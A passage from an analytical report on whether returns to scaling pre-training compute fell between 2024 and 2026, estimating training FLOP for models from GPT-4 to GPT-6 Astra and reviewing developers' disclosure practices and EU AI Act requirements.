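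Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought both sides were partly right, since scaling could work technically while users saw less of the benefit. He was also one of the few people to comment publicly on the loss curves themselves. He had heard nothing from inside the laboratories to suggest that scaling laws were ending. If anything, the curves were "starting to bend slightly" away from a power law, and developers were straightening them by spending more. If a curve flattens while the method stays the same, returns are falling. More training compute can't straighten the curve, because compute is already on the horizontal axis, so the extra money must have gone into something else, perhaps better data. Lambert was relaying what he had heard and gave no numbers, but his account supports the sceptics even though he didn't share their conclusion.

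Nesov objected that nobody had yet run the experiment that could convincingly show a plateau. A single run at one company was weak evidence. Several laboratories would have to train much larger models and fail, which would take at least a few more months. Unlike most of the other arguments, this one rested on a claim about inputs that outsiders could at least roughly check.

### How much compute the released models had used

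In June, five months before the press reports, Patel and Nishball had accepted that capabilities had stagnated since GPT-4. They said the only reason was that nobody had managed to put much more compute into a single model than GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP.

Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the number of chips in the largest clusters. He estimated that the leading models in use in 2023 and 2024 had taken between 2e25 and 1e26 FLOP, at most about 5 times as much as GPT-4. Until 2024, probably no training cluster had more than about 30,000 H100s, enough to perform roughly 1e26 FLOP in four months. Clusters of 100,000 H100s could perform about 4e26 FLOP in the same time, but they had only just become available, and nobody had yet released a model trained on one. Early in 2025, Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* gave much the same account. It estimated from Amodei's remarks about cost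 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken about twice GPT-4's compute.

The next table shows what such increases should achieve if returns stay constant. The middle column uses the scaling exponent from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and the last is based on the assumption that every order of magnitude adds the same number of points on a capability index.

| Increase in training compute | OOM | Expected fall in loss | Gain compared with a 70-fold step |
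|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 5% | 26% |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 8% | 38% |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 11% | 54% |
| 20 times | 1.30 | 14% | 71% |
| 70 times (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 1.85 | 19% | 100% |

Many people remembered each earlier generation of models as using roughly 100 times the compute of the last, and they expected the next models to improve by a similar amount. But the next models used only 3 to 5 times the compute, so people expected three to four times as much improvement as the extra compute could deliver. The small gains of 2023 and 2024 were therefore not evidence of diminishing returns.

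Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra fits this explanation badly. Nesov estimated that it was trained with about 8e25 FLOP, nearly 4 times GPT-4's compute, yet it was only about as capable as GPT-4. Patel and Nishball blamed an inferior architecture. That's plausible, since Google was catching up, but an analyst who attributes every shortfall to poor methods will never find diminishing returns. The architecture explanation would need separate evidence, such as a comparison of the two architectures at the same smaller scale.

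A sceptic could also say that developers did not train larger models because they already knew the results would be poor. Epoch AI finds this argument weak, because there are several other explanations and spending had paused similarly after GPT-3. Methods keep improving, so a developer that waits gets a better model for the same money. A model that costs $300 million to train also needs a cluster that costs $3 billion or more, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade larger partners to build one. By late 2024 those partners were building such clusters. Amazon, for example, was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for Anthropic at a cost of about $6.5 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. Companies can also use these clusters for experiments and to serve customers, but an industry that had given up on large runs would not have been building them.

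### Orion was a larger run

The lack of larger training runs could explain slow progress in the released models, but not the disappointing results from Orion. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September on Orion, which Bloomberg called a "massive" new model, and people inside the company were disappointed with it. This was the sceptics' best evidence, and "wait for the bigger models" was not a specific enough answer to it.

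Gwern had noted that the rumours left out how much larger the new runs were, but the dates and hardware limit the possible sizes. Altman said in May that researchers were training Orion, and the first round of training ended in September, so that round probably lasted about four months. In that time, 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.2e26 FLOP, about 6 times GPT-4's total. With 100,000 H100s, the total would be about 19 times GPT-4's, or 33 times if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation.

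The reported cost of training Orion points to the same range. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, put a large training run at about half a billion dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 3.6e26 FLOP, or about 17 times GPT-4's compute.

Another 70-fold increase was therefore not feasible. Yet two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5. A model with that name would have to improve on its predecessor as much as earlier generations had, and under constant returns there was no reason to expect that much improvement from a 6-fold to 33-fold increase.

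The size of the improvement they did predict depends on which model the employees compared Orion with. About two years of better methods separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, and another two separated GPT-4 from Orion. If methods contribute 0.5 OOM a year, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth about 2.85 OOM of effective compute. Employees who compared Orion with the original GPT-4 should have seen gains from both the extra compute and the newer methods. Those who compared it with GPT-4o should have seen gains mostly from the extra compute, because GPT-4o already had most of the newer methods. The table assumes that GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4 and had methods as good as Orion's.

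| Comparison | Expected gain if Orion took 6 times GPT-4's compute | Expected gain if it took 33 times |
|---|---|---|
| Orion and the original GPT-4 | 61% of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 88% |
| Orion and GPT-4o | 26% | 53% |

A gain "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is normal in the bottom row but a clear shortfall in the top row. The reports referred to "prior models" and "existing models", which could mean the models in either row.

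Bloomberg's comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with constant returns. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took only about 10 times the compute of GPT-3.5. If Orion took at least 10 times GPT-4's compute, then under constant returns its improvement should have been at least about as large, even measured from GPT-4o. Bloomberg's sources saw a smaller one. This suggests either that Orion's compute was near the bottom of its possible range or that something had gone wrong.

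Another leaked detail can support either side. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press reports, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The rest of the run only quadrupled the compute, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about a fifth of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so one should have expected a small further gain.

But a quarter of Orion's run already used 1.4 to 8 times as much compute as GPT-4's entire training. After two years of improvements in methods, OpenAI should have been able to match GPT-4 with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Part of the difference may arise because a model partway through training usually performs worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. The rest would mean that Orion's training was inefficient or that the return to compute had fallen.

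### What else could have gone wrong

The sources themselves gave data as the explanation. In the earlier worked example, a developer with no new text lost almost nothing on its first tenfold increase in compute, so a general shortage of text probably doesn't explain Orion. A shortage of code is more plausible and fits the report that Orion improved more at language than at coding. OpenAI had also trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and one employee told The Information that this might make it resemble those models in some respects, according to The Decoder. If either problem was the cause, more or better data could have restored the gain.

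Post-training was also unfinished. Bloomberg reported that after months of it, Orion was still not good enough to release. The coding failures dated from late summer, perhaps before the initial training was complete. Employees were therefore comparing an unfinished model with finished products, which matters most in subjects such as coding, where post-training helps a great deal.

OpenAI may also have made mistakes in the training itself. Epoch AI says failed runs are not uncommon when a laboratory first trains at a new scale. According to the extract from Seetharaman's article on Slashdot, OpenAI had made at least two large runs for Orion, which suggests that the first went badly.

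Nesov pointed to a technical problem with the new clusters. A model in training adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. Using more chips requires larger batches, and beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns from each adjustment. The H100 clusters could not easily avoid this, because only eight chips at a time had connections fast enough to share the work on one piece of text. Part of Orion's compute may therefore have had less effect than the same number of FLOP in a smaller run. Google's chips did not have this limitation, so it would not explain Gemini's problems.

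Any of these problems could have spoiled a single run. The sceptics could reply that three companies had been disappointed at the same time, which is less likely to be bad luck. That reply is stronger if the three cases were independent.

Suppose an observer initially gave a 20% chance that returns had fallen, and expected a large run to disappoint 90% of the time if returns had fallen and 40% of the time if they had not. One disappointing run would raise the observer's estimate to 36%, and three independent ones would raise it to 74%. But the three companies' runs were not fully independent, because the companies drew on much the same web text, were all training at a new scale, and had their results judged against the memory of GPT-4. The right estimate was therefore between 36% and 74%, and probably closer to 36%.

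The evidence about Anthropic was also disputed. Patel and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic kept it private because it was more profitable to use it to generate training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They named no source either. The two accounts could both be true, because Bloomberg's source judged the improvement against what the model cost to build and run, and a model can fall on its scaling curve and still be too expensive to sell.

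### What a careful observer could have said in December 2024

For the models that people could use, the slowdown since GPT-4 was mainly an input slowdown, because developers had increased training compute by a factor of 5 at most. For the first larger runs, there was some evidence that the return to pre-training was lower than the companies had expected. That evidence came from anonymous sources and had several other possible explanations, but it was too consistent to dismiss. An observer could reasonably have put the chance of a real fall in returns somewhat below 50%. The evidence was not strong enough to show either that scaling was over or that nothing had changed.

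The most useful missing fact was Orion's training compute. If a good set of benchmarks had shown Orion ahead of GPT-4o by a third of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then on the assumptions above, constant returns would imply a training run about 9 times the size of GPT-4's. If OpenAI had disclosed a run only 6 times the size of GPT-4's, Orion would have done slightly better than constant returns predict, and the disappointment would have come entirely from people expecting too much. If it had disclosed a run 33 times the size, the gain per OOM would have been more than a third below that prediction.

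Even the second figure would have left open whether the cause was a bad training recipe, missing data or a lasting fall in returns. To narrow that down, OpenAI would also have had to publish both the loss it had forecast for Orion from smaller models and the loss it got. If the two matched, that would have pointed to post-training or the benchmarks rather than pre-training. A loss worse than forecast would have been the sceptics' first direct evidence, and a second run with the problems fixed could then have shown whether the shortfall was permanent.

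## What the training runs of 2025 and 2026 showed

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Over the next year and a half, OpenAI and its rivals trained several more models large enough to test whether returns to compute had fallen. The compute figures in this table are outside estimates, and some of the ranges are so wide that their low and high ends could lead to different conclusions.

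| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.4e26 to 3.6e26 | 10 index points above GPT-4o, but weak at coding |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5e26 | Not markedly better than smaller rivals |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5e25 to 1e26 | Time horizon 25 times GPT-4's |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1e26 to 1.3e27 | 8 index points above Claude Opus 4.6, two months later |
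| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6e26 to 2.7e27 | 4 index points above GPT-5.6 Sol |

The index points for GPT-4.5 and Mythos are on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Those for Astra are on Epoch AI's version, so the two scales don't match exactly.

### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and elsewhere suggests a total cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million buys 1.4e26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6e26, or 7 to 17 times GPT-4's compute. The usual estimate of about ten times falls within this range.

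GPT-4.5's main disappointment was coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and he called this "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

GPT-4.5 did better on a broad index, scoring 137 against 127 for GPT-4o and 133 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Anthropic figures cited in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, the gain over GPT-4o was 10 points for roughly one order of magnitude more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 15 points per order of magnitude on Epoch AI's scale, but their estimate probably includes some algorithmic progress, so 10 points is not obviously low. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses how pre-training loss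 relates to capability.

GPT-4.5 reduced loss less than GPT-4 did, for a similar increase in compute. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's pre-trained models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and oaoage gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. With about ten times more compute at each step, the loss fell by 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by only 3% from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

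A floor under the loss would make later gains smaller, but it can't explain a difference this large. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor must be lower than that. If GPT-4.5 had removed the same share of the loss above the floor as GPT-4 did, its loss would have been between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the floor.

Sceptics lacked direct evidence like this in 2024, but it may not apply to pre-training in general. The test text is code, and Bloomberg's sources had blamed a shortage of coding data, which would lower performance most on this test. GPT-4 also had better methods than GPT-3.5, so compute did not produce the whole 8%.

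OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the loss rises by about 5% even when the model predicts the text equally well. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 could therefore be larger than OpenAI recorded. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, avoids this problem. Ord worries more generally that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

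### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3, which xAI also released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July, at about 5e26 FLOP. Transformer reports estimates of xAI's largest run that range from close to 1e26 FLOP to 1e27 FLOP, though it considers the higher figure dubious.

According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result while its rivals worked on better algorithms. A modest gap in methods would be enough to explain the result this way. Grok 4 took perhaps 5 to 10 times as much compute as GPT-5. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer whose methods are a year behind would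 lose all of that advantage. If progress is threefold a year, its methods would have to be one and a half to two years behind to lose it.

Grok 4 is poor evidence about returns to compute because its method and its compute both differed from its rivals'. A smaller model that xAI trained with the same recipe would have been a useful comparison.

### GPT-5

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 5e25 FLOP, while its comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 implies about 1e26. These figures are 2.3 and 4.5 times GPT-4's compute, and both are below the estimated range for GPT-4.5. Yet according to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4 used 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and its time horizon was 36 times as long.

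Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much compute lengthens the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. By their estimate, the extra compute in GPT-5 alone would have made its time horizon roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as GPT-4's, so other improvements must account for a further factor of roughly 13 to 17. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7 from compute and 5 from everything else.

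Post-training was the main substitute for compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the techniques behind reasoning models to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

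The figures in oaoage support Epoch AI's account. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, but they scored 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Reinforcement learning and longer answers together thus added 15.5 points to GPT-4o's score for o1 and 22 for o3, while a tenfold increase in pre-training compute added 10. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

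OpenAI could in principle have combined the two methods by giving GPT-4.5 the new post-training, but Epoch AI argues that this was not yet practical. Larger models take more time and compute to run in post-training environments, and OpenAI would have needed more high-quality training problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model and released the result.

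Transformer puts more weight on the shortage of chips. By You's calculation, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would require about 800,000 H100s running for months, far more than OpenAI had. One estimate put inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to increase its capacity tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic.

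Both explanations are probably right, and each made the other more important. OpenAI gained more from a method that needed few chips because it had few to spare. But xAI had enough chips for a larger run and still did not pull ahead, so more chips alone would probably not have given OpenAI a much better GPT-5.

In 2025, capability rose quickly while the compute in the best models' final training runs barely grew. Inputs were still growing, as OpenAI's spending on R&D compute nearly doubled. Returns had not collapsed either, because developers had found a use of compute with higher returns and moved their effort there. Dividing GPT-5's gain by the growth in training compute alone would make returns appear to have multiplied.

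Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. It reasoned that labs could scale up post-training with little extra compute only while post-training was a small share of the total, so GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

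### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first guessed that training it took about 1e27 FLOP, then lowered the guess to 5e26. The lower figure is based on Amazon's Rainier data centre, whose roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips could perform about 1.7e27 8-bit operations a month. Three months on a third of those chips at 30% utilisation gives 5e26. A commenter assumed more computing power and 40% utilisation, and got 1.3e27.

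In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 1e26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company clarified that this included post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Mythos to have used more, and supposed 3e26 for Claude Fable 5.0, a later model of the same class. Outsiders' figures for Mythos differ by a factor of four, or by at least 13 if Anthropic's statement covers Mythos too.

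Mythos was a large step in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads its score from Anthropic's graph as about 161, against 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic fitted two trends, each with a break. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The article's title comes from the second fit, because two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of progress. However, the 8-point gain equals only about six months of progress at the old pace, and the steeper trend depends almost entirely on one model.

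Dividing this gain between compute and other causes requires compute figures for both models. Suppose Opus 4.6 used 1e26 FLOP, the highest figure consistent with Anthropic's statement about most of its models, and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 to 15 points.

| Mythos's training compute | Increase over Opus 4.6 | Gain expected from compute | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | None | 0 points | 8 points |
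| 3e26 FLOP | 3 times | 5 to 7 points | 8 points |
| 5e26 FLOP | 5 times | 7 to 10 points | 8 points |
| 1e27 FLOP | 10 times | 10 to 15 points | 8 points |

If Mythos used 1e26 FLOP, compute explains none of its jump over Opus 4.6. If it used 5e26, compute alone explains the jump, and the return to compute was normal. If it used 1e27, it gained less than its compute would predict, and an analyst could report diminishing returns from the same model that others cited as a sign of acceleration. If Opus 4.6 used less than 1e26, compute would predict a larger jump in each row.

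Whether Mythos's compute was above trend depends on whether the trend is Anthropic's or the whole industry's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 1e27 FLOP is about what Epoch AI's long-run industry trend predicts, but that Mythos may still have been above trend for Anthropic, since leaks described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Anthropic's December disclosure makes this more likely, because if most of its models stayed below 1e26 FLOP, anything near 5e26 was a sharp increase for the company. Anthropic's own trend matters more for judging its progress, because the earlier points on its graph are its own models.

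Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, is the best clue to why Mythos beat the earlier trend. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the pre-Mythos trend, within the error bars, while Mythos scored 5.8 above it. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Only the larger model clearly gained, which suggests that its size was a large part of the cause. But Anthropic might have found a method that works only at large scale, or found one too late to use in Opus 4.7.

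Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but said it could not publish the details. This is compatible with a larger training run, because a research advance may have made the larger run worthwhile. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asks whether Mythos broke the trend and concludes that it was probably an outlier. Epoch AI had not yet scored the model when Todd wrote the article.

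### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, which comes in racks of 72. PC Gamer's article at one point mentions 100,000 racks, but that would be over 7 million chips, far more than any known data centre holds.

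Epoch AI does not appear to have published an estimate for Astra. The next table assumes 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5e15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. The tracking page *GPT 6* dates Astra's pre-training from about January to July 2026. Those dates are one outsider's guess, so the table also includes a run half as long.

| Assumptions | Estimated FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
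|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 30% utilisation, 16-bit | 5.8e26 | 27 times |
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 7.8e26 | 35 times |
| 180 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.6e27 | 70 times |
| 180 days, 35% utilisation, 8-bit | 2.7e27 | 120 times |

Every row in the table is above 3.6e26 FLOP, the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was almost certainly right. If pre-training lasted six months, You's forecast of a 1e27 FLOP run also came true a year early. At 1.6e27 FLOP, Astra would be the first OpenAI model to exceed GPT-4's compute by as large a factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-3's. OpenAI took about three and a half years to achieve that increase.

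Even so, the largest known runs have probably grown more slowly than before. An increase from Grok 4's 5e26 to 1.6e27 in 14 months is about 3-fold, while the long-run trend of 5-fold growth a year would have produced a 6.5-fold increase. Only the last row of the table comes close to the trend. This looks like a mild input slowdown while capability accelerated. An undisclosed larger run could change that conclusion.

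*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an ECI of 166, up from 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 to 15 points, a 4-point gain would take roughly double the compute. If Astra used five times as much compute as Sol, it gained only about half of what constant returns predict. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute Sol used, so outsiders can't tell from these scores whether returns fell.

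Another problem is that some tests leave little room to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a better model could gain at most 2 percentage points. Results also vary by subject. Astra set a record of 170 on Lee's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, 3 points behind Fable 5.1.

### Pre-training recovered before the largest run

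The losses of OpenAI's models are more informative about pre-training than the index is. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little change over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. Rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3, although GPT-5.5 only about matched GPT-4.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with a break in February 2026, in which loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it.

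The timing suggests that larger runs were not the whole cause of the acceleration. Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, and it came out seven months after the break. The earlier part of the acceleration must have come from smaller runs, so better methods or data probably contributed. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute.

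The later losses also show that GPT-4.5's poor result wasn't a permanent limit. OpenAI has reached losses below 0.8, and according to overfeed.news, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. It is unknown whether the old recipe would have reached these levels with more compute. Raschka welcomed the figures but wanted to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. That plot would still combine different methods, but it would show how much of the faster decline coincided with larger runs.

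### The wider trend, and what grew together

Progress across the industry sped up throughout this period. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both came before the press reported a wall, though nobody could have been confident of them then. Epoch AI found that the data fit best with separate trends for reasoning and other models, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This agrees with the ECI, which has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 for other models. By November 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

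Ivanov's recent study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tries to separate pre-training from other sources of progress by comparing open reasoning models whose base models had the same pre-training loss. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same share held for closed models, about 7 of the 14 points they gain each year would come from post-training, inference and other changes that loss doesn't measure, and the rest from better pre-training. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. The share has clearly changed over time at OpenAI, where nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from outside pre-training, but pre-training has contributed much more since then.

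Even a perfect version of this split would not isolate the return to compute, because pre-training loss also falls when data and algorithms improve. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Axios reports that other models also played a significant part in supervising its training.

AI-assisted research grew over the same months. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 15% to 20% faster. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 4 times as productive with Mythos as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress. By October, METR's assessment found a larger effect at Anthropic, but most of the informative evidence was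 redacted. AI assistance therefore probably contributed little to Mythos and more to the models that followed, just as runs grew larger and pre-training methods improved. No public dataset from 2026 shows one of these factors changing while the others stay constant.

### The claims of 2024, two years later

The broadest claim, that AI progress had run into a wall, proved wrong. Capability grew faster after November 2024 than in the years before GPT-4's successors disappointed their makers. Andreessen's remark that more chips were bringing no improvement in intelligence "at all" also proved wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic used additional chips to make much more capable models, although for a year they put few of those chips into larger pre-training runs.

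Reuters attributed to Sutskever the claim that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, which was true only in a narrower sense. OpenAI's pre-training loss stayed almost level from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but mostly because OpenAI kept its models small. The one much larger model improved on the others, though by less than it should have, and the plateau ended early in 2026. Sutskever's direct quotation, that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever, was the better forecast.

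Clark conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks. This was also true of GPT-4.5, but not of the period as a whole, since Mythos appears to have been larger than its predecessors and gained more. OpenAI's own losses now give some support, at least on code, to Bloomberg's report that Orion fell short. They also fit the explanation Bloomberg's sources gave, which was that there was too little coding data.

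Among the optimists, Patel, Nishball and colleagues were the most clearly right. They predicted that new uses of compute would keep models improving, and this came true within months. Nesov was also right that nobody had yet run the decisive experiment, although the larger runs that followed changed too many things at once to settle the question. Altman's "There is no wall" has held up, but it was too vague to be a claim about returns. The OpenAI employee claimed more specifically that training larger models for longer still worked. Astra supports that claim but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the larger run.

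Lambert's report that loss curves had started to bend away from a power law is still untested. A bending curve would explain GPT-4.5's small improvement, but so would a shortage of code, and testing the report requires several models trained with the same recipe. The reports about Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus cannot be tested, because neither company has published what it expected from its model or how much compute it used.

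## What developers would have to disclose

Developers know the inputs that outsiders have mostly had to guess in these disputes. Some companies publish the figures for small models, and European law now requires developers to record some of them for large ones. Even so, the public learns almost nothing about the inputs to the largest models.

### What companies publish now

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The report did compare GPT-4's final loss with the forecast from smaller models, but on a scale where GPT-4's own compute was 1, so readers could see that the forecast was right without learning how much compute the model took.

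Meta disclosed far more in its 2024 paper on Llama 3. The largest model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8e25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100 chips. Readers can check the FLOP total, because 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8e25. But Meta released no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

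*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the latest fall comes from changes to the index, which became harder, kept only 9 indicators the same and added several secretive companies. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

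Nine of the indicators concern compute. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, satisfied all nine. No other company disclosed the compute used for its final training run or for its R&D, and OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none of the nine. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models are thought to use the most compute are the most secretive about it.

IBM broke down the $10 million cost of a model with 8 billion parameters. It spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training and related experiments. So a company can produce such a breakdown, but IBM had less to lose by publishing it than the leading developers would. GPT-4.5's pre-training alone may have cost 20 times as much as IBM's whole project.

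Leading developers sometimes disclose a little. Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to his note, which Willison (2025) reposted, the company said the model did not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP, or about 0.7 to 1.7 times GPT-4's compute. The price, though vague, narrowed the compute estimate more than the upper limit did. But Anthropic did not say whether the price included pre-training, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have shared with an earlier model.

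Companies also publish ratios without the numbers behind them. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It might have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect other research, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would roughly halve the share left for everything else.

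### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its Annex XI, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources used in training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time and the data. They must show this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The public gets only a summary of the training data. In the official template for that summary, developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three broad bands, and the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, probably includes every leading model.

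The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask for the FLOP to two significant figures and an explanation of the estimate. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it doesn't have to include their compute.

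Under the guidelines, developers must count the compute used for pre-training, post-training and generating private synthetic data, including samples they later discarded. They may leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger model that the new one learned from. In the earlier example of a small model that learned from a larger one's text, the developer would report 1.3e25 FLOP for generating the text and training on it, if the text stayed private.

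Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. In the worst case, the true increase behind a reported fivefold increase between two models could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 9.3-fold. That is still much more accurate than outsiders' estimates, and the error shrinks if the developer uses the same method for both models. The guidelines count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a change of number format can still make growth look faster than it was.

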